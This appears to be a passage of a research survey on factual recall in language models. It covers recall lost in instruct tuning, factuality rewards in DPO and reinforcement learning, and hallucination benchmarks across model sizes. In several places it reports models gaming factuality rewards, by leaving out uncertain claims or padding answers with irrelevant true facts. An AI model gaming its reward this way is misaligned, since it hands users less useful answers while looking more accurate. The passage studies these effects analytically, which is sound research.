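The instruct version of Gemma 3 12B was right about half as often as its base. The chat format can't be the main reason, since the instruct model did even worse when given the same unfinished sentences as the base model. Refusals are also an unlikely explanation, because a model has little reason to refuse to complete a sentence about a lake. This looks like a loss of recall, and it contradicts the strong version of the claim that tuning changes only style, which requires the two models to give the same first answers.

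All four instruct models scored lower than their base models. The drop was 35 points for Gemma 3 12B and 29 for Gemma 3 27B, but only 8 each for Mistral Nemo and the older Gemma 2 27B. With 100 questions, an 8-point gap could be mostly chance. Training recipe therefore seems to matter much more than size between 12B and 27B.

Khalil and Mourad then ran their full system on 475 questions covering six kinds of fact, such as stadium capacities, award winners and where people died. The system puts solved examples in the prompt, draws at least 64 samples per question and keeps the answers that recur. On a scale from 0 to 1, replacing the base weights with the instruct weights lowered the score by 0.085 for both Gemma 3 models and by 0.016 for Mistral Nemo, and did not lower it for Gemma 2 27B. These drops are much smaller than the gaps on questions about areas. This may be partly because the full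 task includes easier facts, and partly because a fifth of its questions have no valid answer, so a model gets full marks on them by giving none.

Their comparison of two complete systems suggests which facts lose the most accuracy. When completing sentences, the base version of Gemma 3 27B beat their best chat-based system for the instruct version by 0.203 on areas and 0.156 on capacities, but by only 0.012 on which countries border each other. The systems used different prompts and procedures, so the weights account for only part of each gap. The pattern is still plausible, because far more documents mention a country's neighbours than give the exact area of a lake.

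The headline figures cover only one kind of fact, so they may not generalize to others. Khalil and Mourad also picked each model's best phrasing on the same 100 questions they used for the score, which favours models whose results vary more between phrasings. The 5% limit can mark rounded answers wrong. For example, a model that rounded the area of Lake Constance from 536 square kilometres to 500 would fail. Comparing base and instruct models also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF, so it doesn't show that preference tuning caused the loss.

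### Forgotten or suppressed

Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 models forgot facts they had learned, because the right area often failed to appear in any sample. But 8 to 12 samples are far too few to show that a fact is gone. If the right answer has a 10% chance of appearing in each sample, it will be absent from all 12 samples 28% of the time, and from all 8 samples 43% of the time. At a 5% chance, the figures are 54% and 66%. A fact can therefore look forgotten in this test when it is still in the weights but has gone from being the model's usual answer to a rare one.

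Tuned models also tend to repeat themselves more, as Bai and colleagues point out, so a dozen samples contain fewer different answers. This could explain some of the missing answers, but not why the most frequent answer changed. If tuning only concentrated probability on the answers that were already most likely, the most frequent answer would usually stay the same. Gemma 3 12B's most frequent answer went from right to wrong on at least 35 of the 100 questions, so tuning must have moved probability from right numbers to wrong ones.

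Some evidence for suppression comes from other small models. The probes in *Inside-Out* sometimes identified a correct answer that an instruct model had failed to write in 1,000 attempts. But Becker and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kaplan and others that attributes false statements after SFT to interference with facts the model had already stored, which would be closer to forgetting. Neither study tested the lake areas that Gemma 3 lost, so it is unclear which explanation fits them, and both could be true for different facts.

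A stronger test would draw a thousand samples per question from both versions of a model and train a probe on the hidden states of each version. If the instruct model's probe still identified the right area, the fact would probably be suppressed. If it did no better than chance where the base model's probe succeeded, forgetting would be the better explanation.

The same test could also show which training stage causes the loss. DPO's small effect on MMLU gives some reason to suspect SFT, but multiple-choice scores could hide a loss of this kind. The test could be run on OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B or OLMo 3 7B, which *Represented but misread* (2026) lists among the models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of chat training. OLMo 3 7B also has a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT. If that version still answered the lake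 questions correctly and the SFT version didn't, reinforcement learning would probably not be the cause.

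## Training that rewards true answers

If the weak version of "only style" is right, a small model has stored many facts that it rarely states, and training it with a score that favours true answers should make it state some of them. Researchers have tried this on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first with DPO and later with reinforcement learning. The models gave more correct answers, which the strong version rules out.

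### Ranking a model's own answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used ordinary DPO but changed the rule for choosing the better answer. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and scored each biography by FActScore, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. In each pair about the same person, the higher-scoring biography became the chosen answer. Ten biographies make 45 pairs per person, so they got a large training set without asking people to judge the answers. They did the same with questions about 150 medical conditions.

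They also tried a score that uses no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the Llama model answered it 20 times. The score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. This measures how consistent the model is, so it contains no outside information about whether a claim is true.

The table gives average counts of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2 7B, on people and conditions outside the training set:

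| Training | Biographies, right | Biographies, wrong | Share right | Medical, right | Medical, wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Official chat version, with RLHF | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 63.6% |
| DPO, ranked by Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, ranked by consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |

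Compared with the official chat version, ranking by Wikipedia cut the share of wrong claims by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions. Compared with SFT alone, the model ranked by Wikipedia made about five more right claims per biography and three fewer wrong ones, so it said more overall. Using the consistency score mostly removed claims. Wrong ones fell from 5.2 to 2.1 per biography, but right ones also fell slightly, which makes sense if the model had learned to leave out whatever it was unsure of.

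People also checked an earlier Llama model's biographies against the relevant Wikipedia articles and found that the share of correct claims rose from 58% to 85%, so the model had not simply learned to exploit errors in the automatic checker. GPT-4 rated the new biographies as less conversational in most comparisons. Everyone in the test was well known and had a Wikipedia page, so the results provide little evidence about obscure people.

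*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model to prefer more accurate answers can make it less accurate if those answers were written with the help of documents. Llama 2 7B's FActScore on biographies rose from 39.1 to 55.4 when it could consult documents. Lin and colleagues then ran DPO with these biographies as the chosen answers and the model's unaided ones as the rejected answers. Without documents, the trained model scored only 23.5, and its wrong claims rose from 22.0 to 34.9 per biography. DPO on pairs the model wrote entirely unaided, ranked by FActScore, raised the score from 39.1 to 41.6. Lin and colleagues suspect that the documents supplied facts the model had not learned, and that imitating those answers taught it to write unfamiliar details from memory.

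They then applied this lesson to general chat training, using a model with 70 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO for helpfulness made its biographies 22% longer. Right claims rose from 21.1 to 24.6 per biography, but wrong ones rose from 26.8 to 35.0. The FLAME method replaces human-written answers to factual prompts with the model's own answers during SFT, and adds pairs of answers ranked by truth during DPO. The resulting model made 25.9 right and 28.5 wrong claims per biography, and GPT-4 rated its answers to general instructions about as helpful as the ordinary model's. Some of the improvement came from writing less about obscure people. For the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the ordinary model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a short one.

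Later methods refine the preference pairs. *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains only on the true sentences of the chosen answer and the false sentences of the rejected one, so it doesn't reward false sentences in a mostly true answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses true/false labels to correct pairs in which the preferred answer is less factual than the rejected one.

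### One point for a right answer

A model that writes a biography can select which facts to mention, so a higher share of true claims may come from better selection rather than better recall. Yang and colleagues removed that choice with a prompt that asks a closed-book question and tells the model to reply with a single entity, as concisely as possible and without written reasoning. A judge model, Qwen2.5 72B, compares the reply with a reference answer, and the reward is 1 if the two match in meaning and 0 otherwise.

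The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples five answers to each question and compares their rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five rewards. If one answer out of five is right, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right answer gets +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. PPO, the older algorithm, gave similar results with the same reward.

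The researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so that memorized training answers would not count toward the score. They used a similarity search to find candidate pairs and a language model to check whether each pair matched. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions.

The "base" models in the study are in fact instruct models, so the results show what a correctness reward adds to a model that has already had its chat training. They don't show whether it teaches the model to recall more than its pretrained version could, or partly restores recall that chat training had damaged. Each row below gives accuracy before and after training on questions from the same dataset:

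| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| PopQA, on less common entities | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

All three models gained between 12 and 17 points on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA, accuracy fell for two models and rose for the third, in each case by no more than a point.

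Other training methods improved accuracy much less with the same questions. On Natural Questions, SFT on the reference answers changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +2.6 points. Repeatedly fine-tuning each model on its own correct samples added between 2.5 and 6.6 points. DPO added 0.3 points for Llama and OLMo and 1.5 for Qwen, but its pairs differed from those of Tian and colleagues. The chosen answer was always the reference answer, even if the model would hardly ever write it, and the rejected answer was the model's most common mistake. The weak result is therefore stronger evidence against DPO with reference answers than against DPO with answers the model sampled itself.

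The reward also gives "I don't know" the same zero as a false answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

### Where the extra right answers came from

Yang and colleagues describe the change as redistribution, meaning that training moves probability towards right answers the model could already give. This is the effect a reward for truth should have under the reweighting formula. To test their explanation, they drew 128 samples per test question before training and looked at the questions the model had got wrong with greedy decoding.

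The trained model got about 52% of questions right when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, and about 84% when it had appeared in 65 or more. Even when the right answer had never appeared, training fixed 6–13% of the errors on Natural Questions. The model may already have been able to give these answers, since an answer it gives 1% of the time will be missing from all 128 samples about 28% of the time.

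The pass@k curves also suggest that training did not mainly add facts. After training, the models found about as many right answers in one or two samples as they had previously found in 16 or 32. But by 256 samples, the gap between the trained and untrained models had narrowed substantially, though not to zero. If training had mainly added facts, the gap should have stayed wide. Luck may explain part of the narrowing, because the untrained models' guesses are more varied and so more likely to include the right answer by accident.

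Sampling the untrained model many times and taking a vote doesn't give the same benefit. Choosing the most frequent of 32 answers barely raised accuracy, because a vote selects a wrong answer that appears twenty times over a right one that appears three times.

Yang and colleagues also tested which training questions were most useful. They sorted the questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions by how often the model had answered them correctly, then trained on equally large sets from each group:

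| Right answers in 128 samples before training | Share of the full gain recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

Questions that the model had never answered correctly made up only about 18% of the full training data, yet they were the most useful. Training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from training on everything. This doesn't mean that they cause 83% of the gain in full training, because the percentages for the different groups of questions add up to far more than 100.

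This is surprising, because the model learns nothing from a question until it samples a right answer. But training passed over the data eight times with five samples per question each time, which gave every question another 40 attempts. If the right answer has a 0.5% chance per sample, about 18% of such questions will get it at least once. Each success makes that answer more likely on the next pass, and the average reward on these questions started near zero and rose steadily. The model also learns nothing when all five answers are right, which happens often on questions it nearly always answers correctly.

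Rising rewards on the training questions are limited evidence of hidden knowledge, because a correctness reward can also teach the model a few new facts. If a model guesses that a university opened in 1923 without having stored the date, a reward confirms the guess, and the model can learn the date from it. The higher test scores need a different explanation, since the test questions ask for other facts.

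### Better recall or better knowledge of the test

A sceptic could reply that the models only learned what kind of answer the test accepts. For instance, if a question asks when a book came out and the reference answer is a year, a model that names the decade gets no credit. Learning to give the year would raise the score without improving recall. It would also produce pass@k curves much like those in the study, because the untrained model would eventually give the right kind of answer over repeated attempts.

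The program used to extract models' answers can greatly change the measured gain from training. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examined multiple-choice tests outside the area in which models had been trained with reinforcement learning. With the usual extraction programs, training seemed to raise accuracy by an average of 22.5 points. When one fixed program extracted answers from both the trained and untrained models, the gain shrank to 4.0 points.

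The judge in the study by Yang and colleagues accepts different wordings, so simple formatting should matter less, but their own check suggests that it still mattered somewhat. People accepted 56 of 100 sampled answers from before training and 64 of 100 from after it, while the judge accepted 45 and 59. The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it rejected 11 correct answers from before training and only 5 from after. The improvement in these samples was therefore 14 points according to the judge and 8 according to people. Both figures are imprecise with so few answers, but part of the reported gain may have come from answers becoming easier to grade.

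The gains carried over between datasets, which is the main reply to the sceptic. Yang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, again removing shared facts. Accuracy rose for nearly every combination that did not involve SimpleQA. Habits peculiar to Natural Questions should not help much on TriviaQA, whose questions differ in style and topic. A more general habit, such as replying with one plain name, could still carry over.

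The reference answers used in SFT show a model exactly what kind of answer the test accepts, yet training on them added at most 2.6 points on Natural Questions. Reinforcement learning shows the model no reference answers, so its larger gain there probably didn't come from teaching the same conventions better. On PopQA, however, SFT brought Qwen2.5 7B to 22.1%, almost level with the 22.3% from reinforcement learning, so learning those conventions could account for most of that gain.

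*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) describes training a model on rare facts and testing it on common ones involving different relations, so that the training questions could not give away the test answers. After training, the model produced common facts that the researchers had previously been unable to extract. This supports the view that better access to stored facts is at least part of the explanation.

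### A trained small model against a larger one

Yang and colleagues repeated the Natural Questions experiment with larger models from the Qwen2.5 family:

| Parameters | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.4% | 34.1% | 12.7 points |
| 14 billion | 25.2% | 41.9% | 16.6 points |
| 32 billion | 27.9% | 42.1% | 14.1 points |
| 72 billion | 34.6% | 49.6% | 15.0 points |

A correctness reward can make a small model considerably more accurate without reducing its disadvantage against a large one. After training with this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 72-billion-parameter model without that training. When both models received the training, the gap between them grew from 13.2 to 15.5 points.

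Models of this size improved little on SimpleQA. They answered about 4% of its questions correctly before training, so most groups of five samples contained no right answer to reward. Yang and colleagues blame these sparse rewards, but that can't be the whole explanation, because training on the other datasets provided plenty of rewards and still brought little improvement on SimpleQA. The simplest explanation is that small models have not stored most of the facts it tests, though some may be stored too weakly for this method to recover.

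### Rewarding reasoning that leads to the right fact

Models that write out their reasoning before answering can learn from the same kind of reward. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. The model received a reward of 1 for matching a reference answer exactly and 0.5 for a longer reply that contained one, with a small penalty for not following the required format.

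The share of exact matches on TriviaQA rose by 27.1 points, from 36.5% to 63.6%. When another model first picked out the answer from each reply, the share that contained a reference answer rose by 9.9 points, from 60.1% to 70.0%. Most of the gain in exact matches therefore came from stating answers in the expected form. By the more lenient measure, the score on Natural Questions rose from 30.7% to 34.9%, while the score on SimpleQA rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be chance.

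The reasoning became only slightly longer and didn't look noticeably better. In many of the cases that training fixed, the model named the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the untrained model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on an invented Pakistani writer, while the trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" straight away. Training seems to have made the model more likely to give answers it already knew, more than it improved the reasoning. Still, the TriviaQA gain was larger than the 3.7 points from fine-tuning the model on its own successful reasoning, which suggests that learning from failed attempts helped.

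Very small models may benefit less from reasoning about facts. Ma and Hewitt also tested several models with reasoning on and off, without further training. Reasoning raised the TriviaQA score of Olmo 3 Think 7B from 41.4% to 55.1%, but it raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 only from 11.8% to 12.7%. The smaller model may have stored few facts that reasoning could help it recall. The two models were also trained very differently, so size may not be the only cause.

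Rewarding correct answers in maths and programming doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate about facts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, using six tests that ask for long factual answers. Checkers found support for 38.3% of the claims by the reasoning model QwQ 32B, against 51.4% for Qwen2.5 32B. The other reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models do worse because their reinforcement learning concentrated on maths and programming.

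### Long answers without saying less

A reward for truth is harder to design for long answers, because a model can raise its score by leaving things out. Suppose the reward is $F/(T+1)$, where $T$ is the number of claims in an answer and $F$ the number that a search supports. A single true claim earns 0.50, slightly more than 25 true claims mixed with 25 false ones. Chen and colleagues therefore experimented with two extra terms while training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

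$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu B$$

The middle term rewards detail. $B$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the starting model and 0 otherwise, and it is meant to keep the answers relevant. In the table, claims are averages per answer, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the starting one:

| Reward | Share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
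|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Truth only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Truth and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Truth and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding truth and detail looks best when answers are judged only by their claims, but it also produced the least popular answers. The model had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it wrote that he was an immigration lawyer and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

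The version trained for truth and relevance avoided most of this. It made about 13% fewer claims than the starting model but 5.5 more supported ones, so it did more than remove errors. DPO, with pairs ranked by the same kind of fact check, had a similar share of supported claims (67.8%), but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. SFT on the model's most accurate answers raised the share to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5, which suggests that the gain came largely from saying less.

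These results are weaker evidence of better recall than results on short answers would be, because the trained model may have replaced risky details with safer ones. Chen and colleagues also used models, not people, to check the claims, although the models used during training differed from those used in the final test. In biographies, where the subject is fixed, supported claims rose from 10.3 to 14.8 per answer, and their share of all claims rose from 25.9% to 47.1%.

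## Hallucination rates in small and large models

A correctness reward raised the accuracy of small and large Qwen2.5 models by similar amounts, so the large models remained more accurate. More accurate models don't necessarily state fewer falsehoods, because the ranking of small and large models can differ greatly between tests that encourage abstention and tests that require a page of facts.

### When the test invites abstention

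The 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and each has a short, exact answer, such as a date, name or number. In the first results, from November 2025, Jackson and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%.

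These rates cover only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so the share of wrong answers among all questions is lower. Haiku did not answer 84% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of those, or about 22% of all questions. For GPT-5, the figures are 81% of 61%, or about 49%. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus can be calculated from its accuracy and its overall index of 4.8.

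| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong over all questions | Wrong over attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

GPT-5 gave more than twice as many wrong answers as Haiku because it answered far more questions. When they did answer, the two models were wrong about equally often. One model in the study attempted only 42% of the questions, while every other model attempted at least 65%. Haiku was almost certainly the one at 42%, because its right and wrong answers add up to 38%.

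Accuracy and hallucination rates don't consistently follow size among models of known size either. Llama 3.1 405B is one of the largest open models, but Jackson and colleagues put it in the same group as Haiku, with lower accuracy and a low hallucination rate. The open model gpt-oss-120b was about as accurate as Haiku but less reliable, because it guessed more.

The choice of questions may hide some of large models' advantage. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many leading companies and used the results to keep the test difficult. This probably removed many questions that large models answer easily and small ones miss.

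The link between size and hallucination rate looks weaker still on later leaderboards. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard kept by Jackson and colleagues was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. G9v3-3B came second with 12%. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0%, so MiniCPM5-1B's low rate isn't evidence of knowledge.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest hallucination rates on it, at 4% and 11%. Carbon also has the highest overall index, 54. Its index and hallucination rate together mean that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

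An earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, was nearly as accurate but gave far more wrong answers. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives it an index of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's, which puts its accuracy at about 53%, so it must have answered about 40% of the questions wrongly. Carbon may also have more factual knowledge, since Google doesn't disclose the size of either model and Carbon faced a harder set of questions. But the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 5% with little change in accuracy, probably mostly because Carbon abstained more often.

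### Siblings of different sizes

Comparisons within a model family are more informative, because a company usually trains models of the same generation in similar ways. *Qwen3.5 small models* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives AA-Omniscience results for two small models. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis published results for a much larger pair, Inkling and Inkling Small. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

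| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong over all questions | Wrong over attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.8% | 80% | 70% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14.7% | 82% | 70% | 83% |
| Inkling Small | 31% | 57% | 39% | 56% |
| Inkling | 40% | 63% | 38% | 49% |

In both pairs, the larger model was more accurate but had a slightly higher hallucination rate. The two models in each pair gave nearly the same number of wrong answers over all questions, so on balance the larger model's extra right answers replaced abstentions and partly correct answers. When the larger model gave a definite answer, it was more likely to be right, though the difference between the two Qwen models was very small.

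Despite its name, Inkling Small is a large model, with roughly 270 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes it as a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token. Inkling Small uses 12 billion, less than a third as many as Inkling uses. Artificial Analysis calls Inkling Small's lower accuracy typical of models with fewer total parameters.

The difference in hallucination rate between the Inkling models is less certain. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small*, a page with newer results for the model at its high reasoning setting, gives an accuracy of 30.5% and a hallucination rate of 63% on version 1.1 of the test. The hallucination rate is 6 points higher than in July, with almost the same accuracy. A new set of questions, possibly along with a different setting, therefore changed the rate by as much as the difference between Inkling Small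 and Inkling.

The overall AA-Omniscience index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, improves more clearly with size. Qwen3.5 4B scores −57 and the 9B model −56. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports −42 for the 27B model and −30 for the 397B model. It also says that the 27B model matches GPT-5 at its medium setting on a general index of ability, yet GPT-5 scores −10 on AA-Omniscience. A small model can evidently catch up in reasoning and programming while remaining much less reliable about facts.

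Similarly, the older Qwen3 4B had an accuracy of 12.7%, almost the same as its successor's, even though the successor scored 9 points higher on the general index. The hallucination rate fell from 84% to 80% between the two generations, so the small improvement on AA-Omniscience came from the newer model guessing less.

### Recognizing the subject

A model that writes a long answer about an obscure person can get a date wrong or describe someone else. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, measured these two kinds of error separately in 25 models. They drew random subjects, such as people, businesses and paintings, from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked for an overview of each in about 200 words that included three details. For the actor Robin Williams, these could be his occupation, place of birth and children.

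A program first compared the overview with a description of the subject. Answers failed if the two differed too much, and the rest went through further checks for the three details. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed the first check in 54.8% of the answers they attempted, compared with 11.9% for larger closed models. The gap was smaller for errors in the details, at about 52% for the smaller models and 27% for the larger ones.

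The companies behind the closed models don't disclose their sizes, so the models with published sizes give a better test of the effect of size:

| Model | Declined | Failed the first check, of attempted answers | Failed the first check, of all questions | Details wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 37.9% | 10.9% | 6.8% | 27.5% |
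| gpt-oss-20b | 55.9% | 49.6% | 21.8% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.9% | 22.7% | 13.9% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 21.6% | 21.5% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 3.9% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 23.9% |

The two Llama models declined about equally often, so declining can't explain why the smaller one failed the first check four times as often. This is some of the best evidence that a small model can produce many more falsehoods than a large one from the same family. The GPT-4.1 models almost never declined, and the mini version failed about twice as often as the full version, although its size is unknown.

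The GPT-5 pair shows the opposite pattern on the first check. GPT-5 mini declined half of the questions and, over all questions, failed this check about half as often as GPT-5. It was still slightly worse on details. Large models can also do badly. Qwen2.5 72B failed the first check in 55% of its attempted answers, about the same as the average for the small models.

The program counts a missing detail as an error, so these figures include some answers that are short but true. The first check relies on similarity of meaning and wording, and it agreed with human judgement 79% of the time. Robertson and colleagues also asked for 200 words in a prompt that did not invite the model to decline. This probably makes the test harder for small models than AA-Omniscience, where they can decline to answer.

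### Longer conversations

Larger models also hallucinated less in HalluHard, a test from the Swiss university EPFL and two German research institutes. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the test starts with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model then generates two follow-up questions for each one.

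| Company | Model | Hallucination rate in HalluHard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano | 85.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 71.8% |
| Anthropic | Haiku | 79.5% |
| Anthropic | Sonnet | 65.6% |
| Anthropic | Opus | about 60% |

HalluHard defines hallucination differently from AA-Omniscience. It checks whether the source a model cites exists and supports the claim, so a true claim can fail if the model cites the wrong source. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate to about 30%, a bigger difference than the step from Haiku to Opus.

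Errors also have more chances to spread in long conversations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply appeared again later. A long reply contains many claims, and a model can rarely abstain from every one. This may be why a Haiku model does so well on AA-Omniscience but so badly here.

Measured hallucination rates also depend on the mix of questions. In another experiment, with 350 short questions, models tended to decline when the subject was made up but to answer falsely when it was real and obscure, such as an artwork in a local gallery. The researchers suggest that the training text contains a few fragments about such subjects, enough to prompt an answer but not enough to make it correct. A model may therefore look cautious on a test full of invented names but still make up facts about a little-known painter.

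### Packages that don't exist

Models hallucinate much more often about invented names when the names appear in a programming request. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy, such as one that called for a nonexistent software package, and gave them to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. A response counted as a hallucination if the model wrote the code anyway, even if it added a warning. Across all models, this happened 54% of the time.

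The benefit of size depended on why the request was impossible:

| Type of request | Models up to 7B | Models of 80B or more |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a theorem or contradicts itself | 84% | 32% |
| Needs a package or feature that doesn't exist | 88% | 61% |

One request in the first row was to count the exact number of different items in a stream of data with a fixed amount of memory. A model can deduce from general principles that this is impossible, but detecting that a JavaScript package called "express-fastrouter" doesn't exist requires knowledge of which packages do. Even DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages.

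Small changes in a request greatly affected hallucination rates. Models detected misspelled package names 86% of the time, but when a fictional name was spelled correctly, they made up code for it 94% of the time. Presenting a task as routine work instead of a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 points. The request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the model explained 15%. Adding a few more fictional packages to a benchmark could therefore make a whole generation of models look worse.

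Dasu and colleagues also included 91 similar requests that could be satisfied. Only one of the 1,547 responses was a mistaken refusal, so the models did not achieve low rates by refusing everything.

Two models in the study, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, had the same overall hallucination rate on impossible programming requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives their sizes as 20.9 and 116.8 billion parameters, so the smaller one is slightly above this report's limit for a small model. The larger model did better on tests of knowledge. It scored 80.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while the smaller one scored 71.5%. The smaller model also failed the first check in *KGHaluBench* more than twice as often when it attempted an answer. The equal rates on impossible programming requests are therefore weak evidence of how often the two models state false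 facts in general.

### An old result in the other direction

Larger models once seemed less truthful. "TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" reported in 2021 that truthfulness on its test generally fell as models grew. A larger model can give worse answers because it is better at reproducing the misconceptions in its training text.

The pattern doesn't hold for the chat models in the TruthfulQA results discussed earlier. Llama 2's 13B base model scored well below the 7B base model, but the 13B chat model scored slightly higher than the 7B chat model. Among the InstructGPT models trained with RLHF alone, the largest did far better than the smallest, although untuned GPT-3 showed no clear decline with size on the same measure.

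The 2021 result is therefore a poor guide to current chat models, and popular misconceptions are in any case a special kind of falsehood.

### How far size explains the difference

There is decent evidence that smaller models hallucinate more in the answers they attempt. Within most of the model families tested, smaller models' definite answers were more often wrong, and their long answers more often described the wrong subject. The evidence is weaker that they give more wrong answers across all questions, because a small model that often abstains can give fewer wrong answers than a large one. On the hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it, small models aren't reliably worse, and some have among the lowest rates.

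Training a model to abstain can easily affect its hallucination rate more than its size does. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right subject in 38.8% of all answers. But Llama described the wrong one in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%, because Gemma hardly ever declined to answer.

Abstention can also vary from one prompt to the next. On AA-Omniscience, gpt-oss-120b had a high hallucination rate despite instructions that abstaining was better than being wrong. In *KGHaluBench*, where the prompt had no such instruction, it declined to answer 39% of the questions. A model's hallucination rate on one test is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will guess in another setting.

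Many of the comparisons are hard to interpret because the models' sizes are undisclosed, and because the more expensive model in a family may have had better data or more training as well as more parameters. Artificial Analysis (2025) cites Elon Musk's statement that Grok 4, a closed model, has 3 trillion parameters, and suggests that its size may help explain why it led in accuracy at the time. However, GPT-5, whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed, had the same accuracy after rounding.

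Training data can differ even between open models in the same family. The two gpt-oss models share a description of their data and had similar chat training, but the larger one took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train, almost ten times as many as the smaller one. The larger model uses only about 1.4 times as many parameters for each token (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion), so the extra compute per token probably accounts for a small part of this difference. Unless its training used chips much less efficiently, the larger model must have trained on several times as many tokens, and some of its advantage in factual knowledge may come from that extra text.

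## Why small models hold fewer facts

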